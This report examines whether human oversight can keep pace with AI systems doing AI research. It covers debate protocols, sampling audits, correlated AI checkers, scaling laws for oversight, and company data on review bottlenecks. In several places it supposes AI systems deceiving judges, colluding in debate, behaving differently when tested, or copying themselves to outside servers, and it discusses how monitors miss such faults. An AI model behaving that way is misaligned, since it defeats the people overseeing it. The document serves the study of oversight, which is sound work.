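A constant number of judgements can still be very large. Even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. Those constants were chosen for a proof, and a practical version might need far fewer samples, but the theorem doesn't show that a human team could supply enough. It also guarantees only a 60% chance of the right verdict. Repeating the debate would raise that chance but require more human judgement.

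The theorems give the number of human judgements per debate, so if AI produces twice as many pieces of work and people judge a debate about each, human time doubles. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would use human judges only to train the debaters. After training, debates would run without people, and users would trust an answer if the opponent found no flaw in it. Human time could then stay constant within a generation of AI, even as the AI produces more work. But a developer would have to find out whether debaters trained on one generation's work remain reliable on the next generation's.

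A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), examines how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation made up of s elementary operations, one debater writes down the result of each operation and the other points to a mistake. The judge reads about log₂ s bits to learn which operation is in dispute and three more to check it, which comes to 23 bits for a million operations and 33 for a billion. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, so the amount of reading cannot stay constant. But an extra ten bits for every thousandfold increase in work would hardly burden a human reviewer. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters, and what they write still grows in line with the calculation.

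AI research may not meet the conditions of these theorems. The 2023 protocol covers only work that people could in principle verify by reading a complete written argument. There may be no such argument for a decision that a new model is safe enough to use. The debaters must also predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements must be sound. The theory allows for random disagreement among judges, but it is still an open problem what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

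Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that the debaters will meet the conditions debate requires. The two systems need equal abilities and a real incentive to oppose each other, and one of them has to be truthful. Training favours the truthful one only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold for every question.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Two debaters can both know that an argument contains an error and still be unable to locate it. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. For example, a standard test quickly shows that a very large product of two primes is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater who claims that the number is prime can divide the smaller numbers into ranges and claim that no range contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would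 have to factor the number to show which.

The 2023 protocol avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could check, but that argument may be extremely long. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the second debater an easier task. One debater, the *prover*, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and bets that the estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim and continues until it reaches a question a person can judge.

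Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably choose a true one, for which the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again one level down, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

The theorem limits how much more computing power the honest estimator needs than the prover, but the limit includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for the ten in this example. The method therefore suits arguments that split into very few parts at each level.

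A correct argument is sure to win only if it is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates cannot change the conclusion much. If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it is stable, because a few flawed studies would not reverse the majority. A conclusion that depends on every one of many steps being right is less stable. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This protects against deception, but a developer would lose good work, and in Burtsev's model that loss can stop improvements from amplifying.

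Stability also affects how much computation the method needs. A parameter ρ measures how strongly errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion, and ρ is 4 in the drug example. If such an argument has five levels below the main claim, the honest prover's guaranteed average payoff is 1/4⁶, or 1/4,096. The estimator's errors must be smaller than that. Because its work grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, this multiplies the work by about 17 million. The method improves on writing out the full argument only when the argument can be split in a very stable way. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier preprint whose main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability.

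### Checking a random sample

Chen and colleagues' method has no second debater. A single AI system has to prove to a verifier that it did a task correctly, and the verifier looks at only a few of the human judgements involved. This does not work for tasks whose result depends on every judgement being right, because the verifier would have to check them all. It works for *robust* tasks, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the judgements is wrong. For these, the verifier needs on the order of 1/ε judgements, however many the task contains.

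A reviewer can estimate an AI system's fault rate by checking a random sample of its actions, but may miss rare faults. If a fraction p of the actions is faulty and the reviewer checks m of them, the chance that all m are clean is (1 − p)^m. For p = 1% and m = 300, this is about 4.9%, so a reviewer who finds no faults in 300 samples can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 1%. At ten minutes per sample, the check takes 50 hours, whether the system took ten thousand actions or a hundred million.

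A fault rate below 1% still allows up to 10,000 faults in a million actions. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in N, the reviewer needs about 3N samples, all without faults. If N is the total number of actions, the reviewer would need about three times as many samples as there are actions.

| Actions in the generation | Faults still possible after 300 clean samples | Clean samples needed to show a rate below one in N |
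|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 3 million |
| 100 million | 1 million | 300 million |

A reviewer who never checks the same action twice does slightly better, but must still read 950,000 of a million actions to have a 95% chance of catching the only bad one.

When people review only a sample of AI work, a fixed amount of their time is enough if the developer can tolerate a fixed rate of faults, but the time needed grows in proportion to output if the developer can tolerate only a fixed number. Tolerating a fixed rate may be acceptable for untidy code, but not for actions that copy the model to an outside server, because even one can do the damage.

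The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, they need about 600 clean samples for the same assurance. If the AI system can tell which actions people will check, the clean samples show little about the rest. A developer could reduce the risk by checking every action of a dangerous kind and sampling the others, but if dangerous actions remain a fixed share of the total, the human workload grows in proportion to the total.

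An AI checker can read every action, while people test the checker instead of reading the actions themselves. If they plant 300 faults and the checker finds them all, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of faults of that kind. If a million actions contain 10,000 real faults, the checker should then miss fewer than about 100. Human time stays fixed and the computing it needs grows in proportion to the work, so this arrangement can meet both limits. It fails if the real faults differ from the planted ones, or if the checker behaves differently during tests.

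### Checkers from the same lineage

A second AI checker could catch what the first one misses. If each misses 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time. But models in one lineage may have learned from the same data or the same grader, and so may overlook the same things. For two checkers that each miss a share m of faults, with a correlation of r between their misses, the share that both miss is

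m² + r × m(1 − m).

If each checker misses 10% of faults (m = 0.1) and the correlation between their misses is 0.5 (r = 0.5), both miss 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%, of faults. Out of 10,000 faults, 550 get past both checkers, compared with 100 if their misses were independent. The second checker finds 90% of all faults but only 45% of those that the first one missed.

Adding more checkers may not help. A correlation of 0.5 could arise because every model in the lineage misses the same 5.3% or so of faults, while each model independently misses 5% of the others. A third checker would then lower the joint miss rate from 5.5% to 5.3%, and further checkers could not lower it below that. Three independent checkers with the same individual miss rates would jointly miss only 0.1%. Experiments are needed to measure how much the misses of real AI reviewers overlap, and a developer that multiplies their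 miss rates together without measuring the overlap could greatly underestimate its risk.

Debate can suffer from the same problem, because two debaters trained from one model may share a blind spot, and an honest debater cannot point out a flaw it doesn't recognise. The theorems rule this out by assuming that the honest debater can tell a right step from a wrong one.

### Checkers weaker than the systems they check

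A developer could look for a checker that does not share the fault, such as an earlier-generation model that people have studied for longer. That checker will usually be less capable than the system it checks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimated how much this gap in capability matters. The study had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop or expose an adversary, and rated them using Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead gives the stronger player about a 91% chance of winning. It then fitted lines relating a model's skill at each game to its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking.

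| Game | Overseer's task | Predicted success when the adversary leads by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden adversary among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In all four games, the predicted success rate generally falls as the gap widens.

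These figures are extrapolations from the fitted lines, and they assume the most favourable use of *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Many small steps help when overseers have the advantage over equally capable adversaries. When adversaries have the advantage, a single large step appears to work best, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

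The risk of losing control accumulates sooner when cycles are faster. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half. If each generation brings an independent 1% chance of losing control, the half-life is 69 generations. That is 34 years with 180-day cycles, but less than two years with ten-day cycles. A developer that hands over to a new checker more often therefore needs each handover to be safer, unless the steps become small enough to reduce the risk by themselves.

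The games are rough stand-ins for checking AI research. The models were deceptive because their instructions told them to be, and talking about an escape in a simulation differs from carrying one out. In Backdoor Code, stronger adversaries did better mainly because their backdoors worked more often, and the working ones were no harder to spot. Some of the measured advantage therefore reflects competence at the task rather than skill at deceiving a checker. Debate may also work less well in reality than in the experiment, since advanced debaters might cooperate to mislead the judge.

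### Whether human effort must grow with output

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of AI agents work for several weeks on problems in optimisation and physical science. They estimate that fully reviewing the results would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so they could not dismiss the rest as noise. In discussing this backlog, they cite a theoretical argument that the amount of work left for people is set by how much of the task is new, even when the agents are very capable.

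Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, sets out a model of this kind. A task consists of E decisions, and an agent cannot reliably guess what people want for a share ν of them. People have to specify those decisions, verify the output, correct errors and divide the task into parts. Their total effort is

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the last three terms in the bracket are the effort per decision of verifying, correcting and dividing. Better agents make the bracket smaller, but twice the work still takes twice the effort. In a simulated task of 5,000 decisions, a more capable agent cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, and the effort still grew in line with the task. The simulation only illustrates the assumptions. Liang calls the linear result "essentially bookkeeping", because the model assumes from the start that each decision has a fixed cost.

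If Liang is right, checking exceeds the limit h. A developer whose output doubles each generation could keep human effort constant only by halving the entire bracketed expression each time. Extra staff would not solve the problem, because once Liang includes coordination overhead, four times as much work takes at least twice as long even with the best team size, and total human effort still grows about fourfold.

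The weakest assumption here is that people must inspect a fixed share of the output. Under a fixed-rate standard, 300 samples are enough for any volume, so the verification term shrinks towards zero as output grows, although Liang's linear growth returns under a fixed-number standard. Liang also accepts that automated tests and formal proofs can replace much human verification, and that agents able to learn during a task might need far less guidance. People would still have to specify what they want in novel cases. The time this takes isn't spent on checking, so the limit h excludes it, but it could still delay a generation.

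Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, compares the volume of text AI researchers could produce with the volume people can read. If 10,000 AI researchers each produce 1,000 tokens per second, they write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time can read about 100 million words a day. The AI output is roughly 10,000 times what they can read, and if computing power keeps growing 3.3-fold each year, that ratio reaches about a million within four years. Some AI system would have to compress the output by that factor before people saw it.

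Lermen's argument keeps human time fixed at a thousand readers, so it concerns the standard of checking they can maintain rather than the limit h. A rising compression ratio does not by itself make that standard impossible to maintain, since in theory the judge of a debate can settle a dispute over a billion operations by reading 33 bits. Much of what AI researchers write will also be failed attempts that nobody needs to read. But in a debate, an opponent can point out what matters to the judge, whereas the reader of a summary depends on what the summarising system includes. Lermen's more serious objection is that automated oversight needs an overseer that is already reliable and aligned, and that AI may speed up work on capabilities much more than work on alignment. People may also stop double-checking after a run of good results, so the same number of hours could provide less judgement.

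K. Eric Drexler's account of AI development leaves more room for optimism. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described recursive improvement as an AI technology base advancing "at AI speed", rather than one agent striving to become more capable. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) presents AI systems as products of research and development that provide services by performing tasks. On this view, one can argue that human oversight need not slow recursive improvement. People could set the aims, choose which services to use and examine the most important results while automated research on the underlying methods continued.

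That division of labour would take many human checks off the critical path, so they would delay the research less. It would meet the limit h only if the number of results that need a person's attention stopped growing, and the limit c only if automated tests continued to use few resources relative to the research. It also works better for some products than for others. A developer can test a faster training algorithm by running it and measuring the result. Training data that a model writes for its successor is harder to test, because it may contain a fault that nobody thought to look for.

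## What AI developers report about their own research

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their own research AI systems do. The amount of AI work per employee has risen steeply, so each person has more of it to review. The companies have published much less about how long people take to check that work.

### Code and its reviewers at Anthropic

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic cannot trace every line to its author and some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools. Company leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figures include scripts and experimental code.

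Anthropic reports that a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same account, it gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. The two baselines can't both be exact, because output per engineer stayed flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In March 2026 it asked 130 employees from its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that developers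 can overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

The eightfold increase in code may matter more to reviewers than the fourfold increase in output, because they have to read the code whether or not it is valuable. Taken at face value, the two figures mean twice as many lines to read for each unit of useful work, though they have different baselines. Suppose that in 2024 an engineer spent four hours of a 40-hour week reading other people's code. Reading eight times as much at the same speed and with the same care would take 32 hours, leaving one day a week for everything else, including directing Claude.

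Anthropic reports that human code review has become "a new bottleneck", but elsewhere describes the bottleneck as something that will arise if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it. It gives no figures for backlog, waiting time or reviewers' hours. Code review therefore seems to have started holding up work, but by an unknown amount.

In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. If one person spent 15 minutes reviewing each fix, the review would take about 200 hours, or five working weeks. That is far less than four years, but longer than the month in which Claude delivered the fixes.

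People could check Claude's work less closely if Claude failed less often. Anthropic had a Claude model judge whether coding sessions had clearly succeeded without corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. About a quarter of these sessions still did not meet that standard, and unless people can predict which ones, they have to review them all.

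Some work hardly needs a human reviewer because a timer and a set of tests can confirm the result. For example, Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

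There is no straightforward test of whether a researcher has chosen the best next step in an investigation. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, and asked its models to propose a next step after seeing only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared these proposals with the researchers' own choices and preferred Mythos Preview's proposal 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. A researcher who always followed the model would often have replaced a good decision with a worse one, so somebody still has to judge when to follow it.

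In an earlier study of its staff, Anthropic found that employees used Claude in 60% of their work, yet most said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it. They usually supervised Claude and checked its output. They also said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work Claude helped with. Such work adds to what people have to check. By June 2026, the company had more new ideas, tools and simulations than it could pursue, so choosing among them also took up people's time.

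### Anthropic's index of research automation

In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which covers its AI research and development as a whole. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

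Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Most of the rise came after March, when the share was 1%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. Models can grade far more records than people could, but a model that overrated Claude's contribution would inflate the index. Written records may also miss some human work, such as the hour an engineer spends reading a code change before approving it with one word.

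ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that a person still supervises work that Claude leads. The index measures how much of the task AI does, and this share can rise whether people spend more or less time on checks. Suppose a researcher used to spend three hours guiding a model through a task and checking each step. Now the researcher writes a prompt in five minutes, the model finishes in ten, and the researcher spends two hours examining the result. The researcher's time has fallen by almost a third, but review at the end now takes up nearly 90% of the task's duration.

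Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor screened every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000. If those 30,000 agents made all the decisions, each made one roughly every 80 seconds, and a four-second check would take about 5% of its time.

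A separate system that examines activity afterwards flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these went to people. Even at an hour each, reviewing 50 transcripts would take one person little more than a working week. If Anthropic doubled the number of agents but still sent only the top 50 cases to people, the human hours would not change, so this kind of monitoring can easily keep human time below a fixed limit.

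Whether it also keeps to a fixed standard is harder to tell. The 50 are the cases the system ranked highest, so reading them doesn't show how many serious ones remain among the other 99,950. Even if people also read 300 of those, chosen at random, and found nothing wrong, they could not rule out almost 1,000 faulty transcripts a week.

In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. In the part of that research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. Safety work can include research into new methods as well as checks on current models, so neither percentage measures checking alone. The Business Times reports that Anthropic counted computing power as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, so the percentages are conservative.

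### Agent time and human intervention at OpenAI

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Before June, the ratio was below one, so it more than tripled in about two and a half months.

Running time is a poor measure of output, since an agent that spends the night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem. It does roughly indicate how much activity each person has to supervise. That load also varies widely between people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices outside customers pay, while researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. If output rises in proportion to spending, researchers at the 90th percentile have over ten times as much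 agent work to supervise as the median researcher.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to intervene at least once.

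Researchers intervene in a task to help an agent that is stuck or going the wrong way, whereas they review the finished work to decide whether anyone should rely on it. One task might need only a one-line hint but then take a day to verify, while another might need five corrections and leave almost nothing to check. OpenAI's figure shows that people remain involved in long tasks, but it doesn't measure how long they spend approving the results. Review won't necessarily get shorter if agents need fewer interventions, because an agent can finish without help and still be wrong.

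Interventions can also cause delays. If an agent runs for an hour on a task and waits two hours for a person to give it a hint, the wait takes up two thirds of the total time. The review share covers only checks, so it would exclude this wait. A developer that counted all the time its agents spent waiting for people would therefore overestimate the review share.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. This makes sense for a success rate, but it may remove the tasks that take longest to review. If a classifier could not determine from the records whether an agent succeeded, a person may struggle to do so too.

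To see what researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' tokens into the six phases of Epoch AI's classification of research tasks: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent use grew in every phase between January and August. Research and infrastructure code dominated in January, and use for technical help and for monitoring training runs has since grown a lot. High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the tokens.

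This scheme has no separate phase for checking, so code review, evaluation and sign-off would fall under different headings. Token counts measure what agents do but not how much time people spend. Epoch AI suggests that companies could also use the scheme to survey researchers on how much AI helps with each task. If companies also asked how many hours people spend checking AI work in each phase, the answers would show where human review is concentrated.

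OpenAI also reports that one human bottleneck has eased. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical support on one of its main internal channels. Several teams that held office hours to help with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. OpenAI's staff credit coding agents, which they find very good at this kind of troubleshooting. Faster AI work therefore does not necessarily lengthen every queue for human help or review. Researchers can usually tell quickly whether a repaired experiment runs, but judging whether a new model is safe to use is much harder. People at OpenAI still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

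### Whether progress itself has sped up

If human checks or other slow steps hold research back, large gains in code and agent time should produce much smaller gains in the models. Anthropic tracks gains in the models with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it introduced in its evaluations of Mythos Preview. According to the method guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic can estimate a model's score without results from every test. If scores had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose by 30, the pace of progress would have doubled.

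Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Eight times the code or four times the output might suggest a much larger effect. Human review could partly explain the difference, but so could a shortage of computing power, a lack of good ideas or exaggerated self-reports. The finding also does not rule out a smaller speedup, a brief one, or one with causes other than AI.

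From August to October 2026, METR studied the question from inside the company, using internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Globaia, a website that republishes METR's data, gives the result as a pace of progress of about 2× and relates it to well-specified tasks, but this is a second-hand summary of a single estimate. Well-specified tasks are among the easiest to check automatically, so progress on them could double while work that depends on human judgement sped up much less.

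METR had earlier criticised the evidence in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. The case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the report to rely on. It agreed because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

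METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The sample of 16 was so small that, even if Anthropic had picked people at random and all of them had answered "no", up to 17% of the whole staff might have answered "yes", at 95% confidence.

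METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speedup before full automation. Human review is most likely to fall behind in that period, when AI does most of the work but people still have to approve it. METR recommended a larger and better-designed survey and other kinds of evidence that could give earlier warning of progress. Such evidence could include the length of review queues, which may start to grow well before AI can do a researcher's whole job.

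Companies don't always seek this kind of outside criticism. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have asked for an external review of the next Risk Report, published in August 2026. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

### Measurements that would give the review share

None of these figures shows how many days people spend checking each generation, or whether the same patterns hold at other developers, such as Google DeepMind. Toner and colleagues say the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies. A developer could calculate its own review share from the following records.

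| What to record | Why it matters | Closest figure from Anthropic or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The date each model starts research work | Gives the cycle time | The date on which Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff |
| When each check's material was ready, when people began and when they gave a verdict | Separates waiting for a reviewer from the review itself | Anthropic's statement that code review is a bottleneck, without times |
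| Which work could not continue during each check | Shows whether the check was on the critical path | The 24-hour block on internal use of Mythos Preview |
| How long people and machines each took | Separates human-paced checking from automated tests | Hundreds of expert hours on the Mythos Preview alignment audit, without a breakdown by day |
| How much AI work people read, and which faults came to light later | Shows whether review got faster or only less thorough | About 50 escalated transcripts a week at Anthropic |

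The developer would need these records for several generations in a row, because a single generation cannot show whether the share is growing. It would also have to avoid double counting. If two teams spend the same five days checking different parts of a model, they use ten team-days but delay the model by only five days.

Suppose a developer takes 45 days to build and train a model, 12 days to evaluate it, and three days to put it to work, for a cycle of 60 days. Automated tests take four of the 12 evaluation days, and people take the other eight to read the results and decide. Engineers also spend nine of those 12 days preparing the company's internal tools for the new model. The review share is the eight days of human checks divided by the 60-day cycle, or about 13%.

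If a trusted AI checker did the people's part instantly, the evaluation would shrink to four days. But the engineers would still need nine days for the tools, so the cycle would shorten only from 60 days to 57. The review share is an upper limit on the time a handover could save. To estimate the actual saving, the developer would also have to record how long the work done in parallel with the checks takes.

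Any estimate of how much human review slows research would also have to define what counts as a delay. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, its other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed. A long check can therefore hold back one model while much of the company's research continues, and how much this sets the developer back depends on how useful that other research is for the next generation of models.

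## Field studies of review under rising AI output

Researchers outside the frontier developers have measured how human review changes when AI output rises. This is easiest to measure at software companies, because their systems record when someone proposes a code change, when a colleague first responds, and when the change is merged.

### One company's attempt to double its output

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026), which examined 196,212 code changes made from January 2024 to April 2026 by 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each of them merged per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. By April 2026, it labelled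 about 90% of its code changes as AI-written.

Developers started using AI at different times. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after the developer started, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as a company-wide push for more output. Other influences can remain, because developers chose when to start, and some may have changed their working habits in the same month.

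Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use. The main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Estimates of the average gain after adoption range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Actual output per active developer grew more than any of these estimates, from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, partly because of company-wide trends. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase, including the part that AI didn't cause.

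### How the company absorbed the load

The number of changes at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. That left about twice as many changes per reviewer. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer more than doubled.

Automated reviewers took on most of the extra work. People examined a smaller share of the total, and examined it less closely.

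| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

If the 89% applies to early 2025, the number of changes with no human review grew about ninefold by April 2026. In early 2025, 11 of every 100 changes had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025, and the share with human review had fallen to 68%, so about 99 of those 310 had none.

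The number of changes with a human comment rose by a factor of 1.7, from 39 to about 65 on the same scale. Since there were 1.5 times as many reviewers, the average reviewer commented on only slightly more changes than before. He and colleagues found much the same for the median reviewer, who commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers at this company seem to have had a nearly fixed capacity for detailed review, and the extra changes received less thorough review.

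Reviewers can have good reasons to approve a change without comment. The change may be simple, or an automated reviewer may already have pointed out its problems. But the company measured its success by merged changes. That target gave staff a reason to approve changes and didn't reward reviewers for finding faults.

### Longer delays for the changes that people reviewed

He and colleagues also compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the company set its target, AI-written changes took about 22% longer from the first saved edit to the final decision. The time divides into three phases:

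- writing the change before submitting it, which took about 3% less time;
- waiting for the first human response, which took about 15% longer;
- getting from that response to a decision, which took about 20% longer.

Most of the extra delay came after a person had started looking at the change. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with the changes, rather than that authors had to redo more work. The last phase also includes hours when the reviewer was busy elsewhere or the author had not replied, so it does not measure reading time. AI-written changes may also have been more complicated in ways their size does not capture.

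He and colleagues found that, across the whole company, the time within which 90% of merged changes were finished peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and fell in early 2026. For changes that received a human comment, this time rose from about 63 hours before the increase in volume to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The share of merged changes that received such a comment fell from a peak of about 48% to 21%. The company got faster by sending fewer changes through detailed review, which remained slower than before the increase in volume.

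This company kept its review queue from growing indefinitely by letting work skip review. A developer under pressure to finish its next model could do the same.

### A smaller review share through less checking

The review share can therefore fall because people check less. Suppose a change takes ten hours to write, a detailed human review adds 30 hours, and a quick approval adds two. If 39% of changes get the detailed review and the rest get a quick approval, human checks take an average of 12.9 hours per change, or 56% of the total time. Now suppose detailed reviews slow down to 35 hours but only 21% of changes get one. The average falls to 8.9 hours, and the review share to 47%. The hours are invented, but the 39% and 21% are the company's figures.

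A developer that published only its review share could report this as an improvement. It might be one if the automated reviewers caught everything that people used to catch, but checking that would require knowing which faults got through before and after the change.

He et al. looked for such faults in *reverts*, which are changes that undo earlier ones. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes by the end, and their share of a developer's work did not increase after the developer adopted AI. The researchers also checked whether authors soon had to repair AI-written code. In the week after merging an AI-written change, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general.

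This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues claim no more than that. Less reassuringly, they estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many changes of all kinds. They did not have the company's records of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

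A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. The revert rate therefore misses:

- faults that nobody has noticed, such as a security hole that no attacker has used yet;
- faults that somebody repairs by adding new code;
- faults that are too costly to undo because later work depends on them;
- code that works but that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

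Fewer people reading the code may notice fewer faults, so less review could *lower* the revert rate. A company-wide rate also doesn't show whether the faulty changes were the ones that no person reviewed. To find out, the company would have to link each revert to the change it undid and compare the revert rates of human-reviewed changes and similar changes without human review.

The measure would miss even more in AI research. A bug in an experiment can make a useless method look good without causing any visible failure, so nobody has a reason to revert the code. Even if somebody does, any training data the code has already produced remains.

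### From written code to released software

A merged change still has to be released before people can use it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. With all the tools they studied, developers made 180% more commits (saved sets of edits) and worked on 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases.

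These headline figures somewhat exaggerate the gap. The 180% includes agents that work on their own for long periods. According to Eastwood's MIT Sloan School of Management article, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers calculated no effect on releases for those agents, because the agents cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose 140%, still far more than 30%.

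Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the work from the stage before with effort at the current stage, much of it human. How easily one can replace the other depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, and their results fit a low value of 0.25. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and nothing else changes, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

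[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3),

where θ is the percentage by which the stage's output initially rises for each 1% increase in the work it receives. If θ is 0.5, twice as much incoming work raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%. After the first doubling, extra code is almost worthless unless the later stages speed up too.

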